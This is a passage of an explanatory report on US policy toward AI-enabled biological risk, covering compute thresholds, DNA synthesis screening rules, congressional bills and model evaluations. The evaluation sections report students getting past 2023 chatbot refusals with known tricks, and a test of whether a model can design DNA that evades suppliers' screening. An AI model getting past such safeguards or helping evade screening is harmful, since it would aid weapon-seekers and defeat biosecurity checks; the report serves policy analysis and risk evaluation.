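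6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold but only a forty-fifth of the general one. A model with 40 billion parameters would have crossed the biological threshold after training on about 420 billion nucleotides, less than a twentieth of the number used to train Evo 2.

A smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides. The same formula gives 1.008 × 10^23 operations, less than one per cent over the threshold. Its legal status was also unclear, because 7 billion parameters are fewer than the "tens of billions" in the definition, but the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold. Nobody had to settle the question, because Trump had revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released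 in June 2024, did cross the threshold while the rule was in force. The company said that training it took more than 10^24 operations.

The threshold of 10^23 operations was a reasonable way to decide which developers to question, but officials could not use it to identify dangerous models, because the number of training operations does not measure how dangerous a model is. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data as a precaution. If it had included them, the model might have been considerably more dangerous with the same number of operations. A small model trained on a well-chosen set of dangerous sequences could also stay below the threshold.

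### The Homeland Security report

Section 4.4 was the only part of the order devoted to CBRN threats, and its first sentence called for "a particular focus on biological weapons". It commissioned two studies. For one of them, the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and how AI might help counter them. The department had to consult AI companies, academics and independent testers, identify which types of model posed a risk, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee them. Section 4 commissioned no equivalent study of how AI systems might escape human control.

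The department completed its report in April 2024 and later published it. The report concluded that advances in AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill. It also warned that American rules on biological and chemical security had gaps where AI could make both deliberate and accidental harm more likely. The recommendations dealt mostly with shared guidelines and with communication among agencies, developers and scientists.

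The report is good evidence of what officials had come to believe a year after the first briefings. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because the department consulted experts and did not run trials. Many of those experts worked for the companies and research groups that had raised the alarm in 2023. The report's point about gaps in the existing rules does not depend on their forecasts, because privately funded laboratories faced little oversight whether or not chatbots could help someone make a weapon.

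### The National Academies report

The order also required the Defense Department to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, and what dangers might come from training AI on the government's own biological data. As CSET noted, the government owns, partly funds or contributes to some of the largest databases of DNA sequences and protein structures. Under section 4.7, agencies had to review the security risks of the data they released, including its possible use to train AI for weapons.

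The Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, two months after the revocation. The committee concentrated on tools trained on biological data, so its findings say little about Amodei's worry that a chatbot might coach a novice. The main findings were these:

- AI tools could already design fairly simple biological structures, including toxins.
- They had only a limited ability to predict how changes to an existing pathogen would affect complex traits such as how easily it spreads.
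- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the data to train one did not exist.
- Someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory, which takes skill and equipment that AI did not replace.
- The same tools could improve disease surveillance and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

The committee recommended watching for developments such as a new dataset linking viral sequences to how dangerous the viruses are, and reassessing the risk if they appeared. That approach suits a field where conclusions can go out of date quickly, and one of the committee's soon began to. In August 2026, *Science* published a successful attempt to engineer new viruses with AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and such viruses are much simpler than most that cause human disease. The committee's finding about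 laboratory work has held up better. Experts told the newspaper that turning a digital design into a living organism was still a major hurdle, although companies are trying to automate laboratories.

### Screening as a condition of research money

Section 4.4(b) had the most practical effect. Its stated reason was that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. The government could not require most suppliers to screen purchases, so it used its power over its own grants. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

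OSTP issued the framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The deadline had been two days earlier, a Saturday. The framework covered benchtop synthesis machines, whose inclusion CSET had listed as an open question when the order came out.

A university laboratory with a federal grant that wanted a strand of DNA 300 letters long first had to find a supplier that had signed a pledge to follow the framework. The supplier checked who the customer was and compared the strand with known sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If there was a match, the supplier also had to establish that the customer had a legitimate use for the DNA. Warning signs included an unverifiable identity and a request to mislabel the package. A supplier that remained suspicious was to report the order, for example to the FBI.

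Suppliers had to screen strands of 200 nucleotides or more, and the minimum was to drop to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the framework. A shorter minimum catches smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence but produces more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches with harmful ones. From the same date, suppliers were also to check a customer's orders together, in case several harmless-looking pieces could be combined into something dangerous.

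The weak point was that suppliers vouched for themselves in a signed statement, and nobody had to test whether their screening worked. OSTP (2024) tightened the wording that September. Someone with authority over the company had to sign the statement, and the company had to renew it every year and tell customers if it stopped complying. But the revision added no outside check, and it gave researchers and their institutions until April 2025 to comply.

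CSET had pointed out a larger limit in 2023. A rule tied to federal funding would cover most biological research but not a lone attacker without a grant. This gap matters because fear of lone attackers prompted the rule. The rule could still help indirectly, because a supplier that screens orders for its university customers may find it simpler to screen every order.

### What survived the revocation

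Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop whatever hindered American leadership in AI. The duty to report on powerful models depended on the revoked order and ended with it. The National Academies already had a contract, so their study went ahead. The screening framework was a separate document that agencies such as the National Institutes of Health had written into their own funding rules, and nobody explicitly withdrew it.

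The requirement was due to apply to new grant applications by 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order kept the link to federal funding, called for penalties, and asked for steps to cover laboratories that receive no federal money. Universities knew the rule would change but had no details of what the new one would require.

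Executive Order 14292 was mainly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The Trump administration has embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory that did such work. Synthesis screening therefore had support for a reason largely unrelated to AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's political momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, suppliers that wanted common rules, and biosecurity incidents.

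Specialists had wanted mandatory screening for decades before anyone worried about chatbots, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems that the AI warning was powerful. Biological risk also did not protect the parts of Biden's order that regulated AI companies. Trump revoked the reporting duty even though it listed biological weapons first.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's January order had also called for a national plan on AI, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It was mostly about speeding up AI development, but it had a short section on biosecurity with three recommendations:

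- Every institution that receives federal research money should have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government should enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' own statements.
- OSTP should bring agencies and companies together to find a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A buyer whom one company turned away could then less easily go to another.
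- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation should work with security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks.

The plan imposed no duties on AI companies like those in the 2023 order, and its tests depended on developers' cooperation. But it identified the main defect in the 2024 framework and accepted the claim that AI could help people make dangerous pathogens. The change of president therefore altered the government's methods for addressing biological risk more than its view of that risk.

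Elsewhere the plan called for research on how AI systems reach their outputs and how to control them. It presented this research largely as a way to make AI reliable enough for defense and other demanding uses. Biology, by contrast, had its own section with steps that officials could start on.

### The White House loses its specialists

The 90-day deadline for a new framework passed on 3 August 2025 with nothing published. By then most of the people who might have written it had left. The White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic office and closed the National Security Council's health security unit, according to former officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Reorganisations also broke up parts of the national intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

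Besides the junior fellow, the people filling in included a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in biology, and an Air Force doctor. One former official said the administration had "kneecapped" its own ability to make lasting policy. The four officials were anonymous and may have resented the cuts, but three of them had worked for both Trump and Biden, so party loyalty does not obviously explain what they said.

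The cuts probably contributed to the delay. The May 2025 order also set a 120-day deadline for a new policy on high-risk research, but OSTP approved that policy only on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Because both policies were late, a shortage of people seems a likelier cause than a disagreement about DNA in particular. A White House official gave the newspaper a different explanation, saying that the Biden-era policy was inadequate and technically limited despite the large staff behind it, and that the administration was working to strengthen it. The policy that eventually appeared was stronger, but this does not explain why it took so long.

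The high-risk research policy restricts gain-of-function work that the government considers dangerous, as well as certain research abroad. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the old rules focused on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones focus on an experiment's possible consequences. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Some scientists complained that the policy was vague and could hinder legitimate research.

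By August 2026 the White House had begun to rebuild its biosecurity capacity. It had revived its pandemic office that spring as Ebola spread in Africa. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A former leader of the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine programme was working at the Pentagon on using AI to develop defenses against pandemics and biological attack.

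The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the administration's change of attitude to AI models that proved able to hack into computer networks that spring. If that is right, concern about hacking helped revive official interest in biological risks. Funding had not increased by then. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments had peaked in 2024 and dipped in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

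### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It replaces the 2024 framework. Once fully in force, it will also supersede the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The biggest change is that suppliers no longer vouch for their own screening. NIST will set screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test whether screeners catch orders designed to get past them. The comparison below draws on CITI Program's account and on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

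| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same, including organisations to which recipients pass the money on |
| Shortest strand screened | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| How a supplier qualifies | It signs a statement each year | It uses a screener that NIST has verified, meets other conditions and appears on a public list |
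| Benchtop machines | Buyers must use manufacturers that follow the framework | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Penalties | None set out in the framework | Immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years |

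The penalties could be powerful because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university with hundreds of laboratories therefore has good reason to buy all its DNA from approved suppliers, including DNA bought with private money.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so as of December 2026 the strictest parts are not yet in force. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, relayed *Science*'s interviews with three specialists. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Esvelt, who had bought the DNA for the 2023 demonstration, welcomed the policy but said that some key wording was vague and that strands shorter than 50 nucleotides would still go unchecked.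 Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that benchtop machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines.

NIST may struggle to carry out its duties under the policy. Endy said the agency had a great deal to do in a short time, with no guarantee of funding, and the policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST verifies screeners slowly, either the deadlines will slip or researchers will have few approved suppliers. A future president could also revise the whole policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

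The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages screening of every order but provides no means of enforcement, and a supplier with only private customers can still save money by not screening. The May 2025 order had called for steps to close this gap, but a condition on federal grants applies only to grant recipients. Closing the gap would take an act of Congress, and bills in both chambers would make screening mandatory for all suppliers.

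## Bills and appeals to Congress on synthetic DNA

Members of Congress first proposed compulsory synthesis screening in July 2023, the month Amodei testified. Congress had not enacted it by December 2026, although members of both parties, the heads of leading AI companies and several large DNA suppliers supported it. The main bills would regulate companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it, but not impose duties on AI developers.

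### The bills of 2023

That July, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, sponsored two bills. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which he introduced with the Republican Ted Budd, would have required the health department to study whether AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which he proposed with Representative Anna Eshoo, would have required the same department to write screening rules for DNA suppliers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* that the second bill was the first to propose mandatory screening.

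Neither bill passed. President Biden's order then did part of what each had proposed by requiring a Homeland Security study and making screening a condition of grants. This may have made legislation seem less urgent. Five Democrats and five Republicans, led by Representative Julia Brownley, wrote to the White House in favour of mandatory screening.

### The hearing of December 2025

On 17 December 2025 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held a hearing on AI, biology and biosecurity. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins asked Congress for five things, which Pannu (2025) set out in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*:

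- authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define which biological AI models pose serious risks to society
- money for the centre to track what chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots can do in biology
- controls on the most sensitive biological data
- laboratory safety rules that cover organisms and toxins designed with AI
- a law on gene synthesis

Screening was therefore one item on a list mostly about AI. Pannu told the subcommittee that AI companies could choose to report their safety tests to the centre but that no federal law required them to. Even so, none of her five requests was for compulsory testing of chatbots. Her firmest proposals on AI were about specialised biological models, which developers often released without basic safety assessments. She thought, for instance, that the rules might have to forbid developers to publish a model that could reliably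 design working viruses.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) includes three exchanges from the hearing. Representative Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could help identify biological risks, and Diana Harshbarger asked about early signs of misuse. Russ Fulcher asked what Congress should do beyond President Trump's order of May 2025, and Pannu replied that the order called for legislation to make screening mandatory. None of the exchanges was about rules for AI companies or loss of control, but the Republican majority chose them and all three questioners were Republicans, so they are a poor guide to the whole hearing.

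### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. In a statement from Cotton's office, Klobuchar warned that people could use genetic material to create biological weapons, a subject she had not raised at Amodei's hearing in 2023.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear anywhere in the bill. The closest it comes is a remark that DNA synthesis is becoming more accessible "along with the ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences". The Commerce Department would have a year to write regulations with these main requirements:

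- Suppliers must screen orders against a government list of dangerous sequences and verify that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. The same duties apply to companies that make or resell synthesis machines.
- Suppliers must be able to share information about suspicious orders, while protecting customers' privacy, so that someone cannot avoid detection by buying pieces of a pathogen from several companies.
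- The government must audit suppliers and test them at random intervals with disguised dangerous orders.
- Anyone who receives federal funds must buy only from suppliers that comply.

The Attorney General could sue a supplier that broke the first of these rules. A court could order the supplier to stop and to pay up to $500,000 if it was an individual or $750,000 if it was a company. The bill does not specify whether that limit applies to each order or to a whole lawsuit, which would matter to a company that ships thousands of orders a week. Suppliers that failed an audit would get a grace period to fix the problems.

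The bill covers foreign companies that sell to American customers. In a 2026 policy brief on the politics of screening, Hopkins argues that access to the US market could therefore spread screening abroad without a treaty. But the bill does not cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, and a company that resells DNA without making it seems to fall outside the definition. The bill also does not set a minimum strand length or require suppliers to keep records of their orders, although the department could add both. The clause on lawsuits refers to a subparagraph that does not exist. A committee would normally correct such problems, but the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill in January, had not sent it to the full Senate by November.

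The DNA industry gave unusually strong support to a bill that would regulate it. Cotton's office listed the large suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the endorsers. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs endorsed the bill that summer, according to the August newsletter of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which advises Congress.

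### The open letter of June 2026

The largest public appeal was an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, organised by the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. The foundation posted it on 4 June 2026, though GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that it was published late on the evening of 3 June.

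The signatories asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of synthesis machines, screen requests and verify customers. They also wanted suppliers to record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. They wrote that Congress should act "this session" and that states should consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

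They wrote that AI systems outperformed virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence on what this meant for present threats was "genuinely mixed". They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

Some headlines went further than the letter. Fortune ran Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, under a headline in which the executives warned that AI was making it "too easy" to create bioweapons. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* (2026) presented a result about answering experts' questions as one about teaching beginners.

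The letter had 69 signatories in its main list, and nearly 60 more people added their names. The main list included:

- **AI companies:** Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta
- **DNA makers:** eight executives of Twist, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM, one of whom chaired the industry's screening consortium
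- **Biosecurity specialists and former officials:** Esvelt, Relman and Weber, among others
- **Sceptics of claims about AI risk:** Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Ben Brooks, another signatory, called them "unusual bedfellows" in remarks quoted by Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Kapoor's signature is the most informative, because he has no AI product to defend and doubts many predictions of catastrophe. He and his co-author Arvind Narayanan have argued that the main defences against misuse should be at the points where an attacker tries to act on a model's advice, and DNA screening is one such defence. Bengio and Russell, who had warned senators mainly about loss of control, did not sign, though they may not have been asked.

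### Why regulate DNA sellers and not AI developers?

Supporters of screening regard the purchase of DNA as a physical bottleneck. Safeguards on one company's chatbot don't stop a would-be attacker from getting advice from another chatbot, a downloadable model whose safeguards someone has removed, or a textbook. But anyone who wants to build a virus from synthetic DNA still has to get the DNA, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary who heads NTI, gave this as a reason for signing the letter and called obtaining synthetic DNA a critical point.

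Screening would be useful even if chatbots gave attackers no help. ARI estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide can already engineer pandemic viruses. The estimate is necessarily rough, but even a tenth of that number would be a reason to check orders. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* says voluntary screening has not been enough, because tests have shown that a determined buyer can get hazardous sequences from suppliers that screen badly or not at all. ARI reports that several American companies would ship fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

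Screening DNA orders would not detect an attacker who steals a pathogen or takes one from nature. AI may also weaken screening by designing dangerous sequences that look unlike any on the government's list. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would partly address this by having NIST develop software that predicts what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known ones.

Asking for this law cost the AI companies nothing, because DNA suppliers would pay for the audits and customer checks and face the lawsuits. Altman and Amodei had both asked Congress for rules on AI models in 2023. In June 2026 they signed a letter that requested rules for DNA suppliers but none for AI models, although a company worried about its own product might be expected to start with rules for that product.

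That does not show that they were trying to shift the burden. A letter about one measure need not list everything its signatories want, and the companies have separately taken positions on general frontier AI bills. The objection would be much stronger if they had used screening to argue against rules for their models, but they did not do so in the letter. DNA makers also wanted the law for their own reasons. As NTI notes, careful suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip the checks, and a law would make those firms bear the same costs.

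The suppliers' enthusiasm also raises a worry about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals. Hopkins counts it among the main challenges for screening policy. In response to this worry, *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, says that free and low-cost screening tools are already available. But suppliers also need staff to check customers' identities and decide whether ambiguous matches are dangerous, which would burden a company with ten employees more than Twist. The bill might reduce this difference by letting suppliers ask the government for help with ambiguous results.

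Congress could regulate both AI models and DNA synthesis. Pannu asked for a gene synthesis law alongside authority over risky biological models, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations on general-purpose AI, biological AI tools, biological data and DNA synthesis. A chatbot that refuses to help may stop someone from planning an attack, and a DNA supplier may still stop someone who already has a plan by refusing the order.

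### How much became law

Senator Jon Ossoff, whose question had prompted Altman's remark about biological agents in 2023, took up the open letter within weeks. On 10 July 2026 he announced an inquiry to the White House science office (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He wanted screening and traceability, and said it was unclear whether the office had replaced the 2024 framework. Congress's research service could not find out either, according to the legislative news service Legis1 (2026). The replacement came four months after Ossoff's announcement. His inquiry may have added pressure, but the policy was already almost a year overdue in July.

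The House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act on 20 July without a roll-call vote. The bill would have NIST research better screening methods and bring companies, universities and others together to agree on best practices. It would authorise $5 million a year for five years, from within NIST's existing authorisation. According to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), Representative Brian Babin, who managed the debate, assured members that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". Its sponsor, Andrea Salinas, mentioned AI-designed sequences and Twist, which has operations in her Oregon district.

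A second House bill on screening, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Pannu had testified before one of the committee's subcommittees.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | 2023 | Commission a study of AI and biological risk | Lapsed in January 2025 |
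| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | 2023 | Make DNA suppliers screen | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | 2025 | Fund research and voluntary standards | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | January 2026 | Make DNA suppliers screen, with audits and penalties | Senate committee |
| H.R. 10197 | August 2026 | Improve the security of DNA synthesis in commerce | House committee |

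The bill that got furthest would not require any supplier to do anything. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation had called mandatory screening "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" in June, but Congress did not pass it, despite the lack of open opposition. Hopkins blames general congressional gridlock. The White House policy of November 2026 may also reduce the pressure on Congress to act, as Biden's order perhaps did.

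States could act before Congress does. California's existing requirement applies only to the California State University system, according to The Counterfactual's *S.3741 and the Art of Not Dying*. A broader California bill, AB 1864, would make suppliers screen orders and customers. One of the letter's signatories welcomed the bill in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, but warned that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

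Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to merge the Senate bill and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published a letter to the incoming Congress with seven steps for its first 100 days. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) describes four of them, none of which is DNA screening. The four include an early-warning system for biological attacks and cyberattacks and a body to decide which agency leads on each threat.

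In August, Gates had also warned of AI systems that humans might struggle to control, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). In the December letter, according to Faisal, he said he was warning about people misusing AI, not machines turning against humanity.

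## Expert questioning and benchmark tests of AI models

The first tests of AI models for biological danger consisted of asking them questions. In red-teaming, specialists improvise questions, follow up on interesting answers and judge the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, which testers can use on one model after another. Neither method measures uplift directly, because neither has a beginner try to use the answers.

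Officials saw results from expert questioning and benchmark tests first, mainly because these methods are fast. A researcher who worked on a 2025 laboratory trial wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial had taken a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four leading models during the trial. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is long enough to run a benchmark but not a laboratory trial.

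### Gryphon Scientific's questions

Casagrande described his company's tests in a statement for a Senate forum titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" on 6 December 2023. His staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, asked the models several dozen questions at least ten times each. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus about as well as a postdoctoral researcher.

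The models nearly always answered some critical questions accurately, and they got almost all the questions right at least sometimes. The second standard is easy to meet, because a model that is right only one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts. An expert who reads all ten answers can identify a correct one, but a novice who asks once will probably be misled. Errors also accumulate over a long project. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on each of ten steps, it gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

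Ten attempts are also too few to track improvement, since a model that gets a question right half the time will usually score from three to seven. But Gryphon asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times for its comparison with simulated earlier models, which did significantly worse. Even if 10,000 was the total across all questions, each one got hundreds of attempts, enough to detect a change of several percentage points.

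Casagrande inferred from the comparison that the next generation of models, which might arrive in 2024, would make fewer of the mistakes that limited the 2023 models. He wrote that if his team had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low. A year later, "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available". His timetable was shorter than the two to three years that Amodei had given senators in July.

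The comparison supports the first part of this forecast well. If models had improved that much in a year, developers were likely to improve them further. But a model that answers more questions correctly aids misuse only if those answers are what an attacker lacks, and Casagrande had not tested that. The scores did keep rising, but it is less clear whether his date was right, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of developers' risk levels, lists a model released in 2024 as still below the "High" threshold for biological risk.

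### An hour in an MIT classroom

The best-known early test was less systematic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues), published in June 2023, the month before Amodei testified, described an exercise that Esvelt had devised for a course at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour with GPT-4 and other chatbots. The chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic and outlined how someone might obtain them. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third encountered none.

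Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a pandemic agent, chatbots would make it accessible to many people, including people with little laboratory experience. But the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. None of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one, and for one virus the chatbots left out an essential requirement.

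Soice and colleagues called it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, and they could use search engines on their own devices. No group worked without a chatbot, so there is no way to tell how much the chatbots contributed. The students also did not have time to ask for help with a full laboratory procedure. The researchers replied that published instructions were so detailed that there was little need to ask. If so, this suggests that the students would have done nearly as well with a library.

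The exercise was better evidence about safeguards, because it showed that beginners could get past the ones models had in 2023 within an hour. Soice and colleagues proposed that outside specialists test new models before release, and that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimated that these were less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They also wanted suppliers to screen all synthetic DNA, which Esvelt was already working towards through the SecureDNA Foundation.

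### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025 testers had a much better measure, the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit with which Esvelt was also affiliated, built it with the Center for AI Safety and 57 expert virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Some include images, and in the usual version a question can have several correct options, which makes the answers hard to guess. The experts averaged 22 per cent.

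OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that o3 scored about twice as high as the experts on the questions without images, but it probably still got more than half of them wrong.

Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each of eight biology benchmarks ten times. The top score on the virology questions more than quadrupled over the period. These results confirm that models were improving quickly at specialist questions. Amodei's public testimony did not include a comparable series of scores over time.

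The test is also harder to dismiss than one based on textbook facts. Virologists learn to troubleshoot mostly through experience, so the questions cover some of what people mean by tacit knowledge. However, each question already describes the problem, often with the relevant details picked out. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and have the manual skill to carry out that advice.

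The published result compares a model with experts. A model can answer questions better than a virologist and still make little difference to someone who cannot keep cells alive in a lab. To find out whether AI adds to what books and the internet offer, researchers would have to compare novices who have a model with novices who have only those sources.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar result in 2025, finding that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. The institute does not sell models, which gives more reason to trust its tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also did better than the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

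The test no longer separates the leading models very well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied the model in September 2026, lists scores of 58 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 59 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Claude Opus 5. On an older version of the testing software, Opus 5 had scored three points higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful.

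### Why Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's policy requires stricter protections when a model reaches a danger threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, under the second condition. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

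Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers the tests behind the decision, which included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming and trials with people. The decision did not establish that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. Benchmarks are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that knows much less than an expert is unlikely to replace one, so companies could take reassurance from low scores. Once models outscored experts, the scores were no longer reassuring, but they still did not establish that a model would let a novice do anything new.

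Separate AI systems monitored conversations with Opus 4 and blocked a narrow class of information about CBRN weapons. More than 100 security measures made the model harder to steal. The rules on use addressed only CBRN weapons, although some of the security measures would also hinder a thief with other aims.

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
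- **CB-2:** the model can take the place of the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

OpenAI divides the risk in roughly the same way, with its High level covering help for novices with known threats and its Critical level covering help for experts with new ones.

### The system cards of autumn 2026

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test, which appeared in several earlier system cards, because the marking scheme might pass designs that would not work in a living organism and reject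 some that would.

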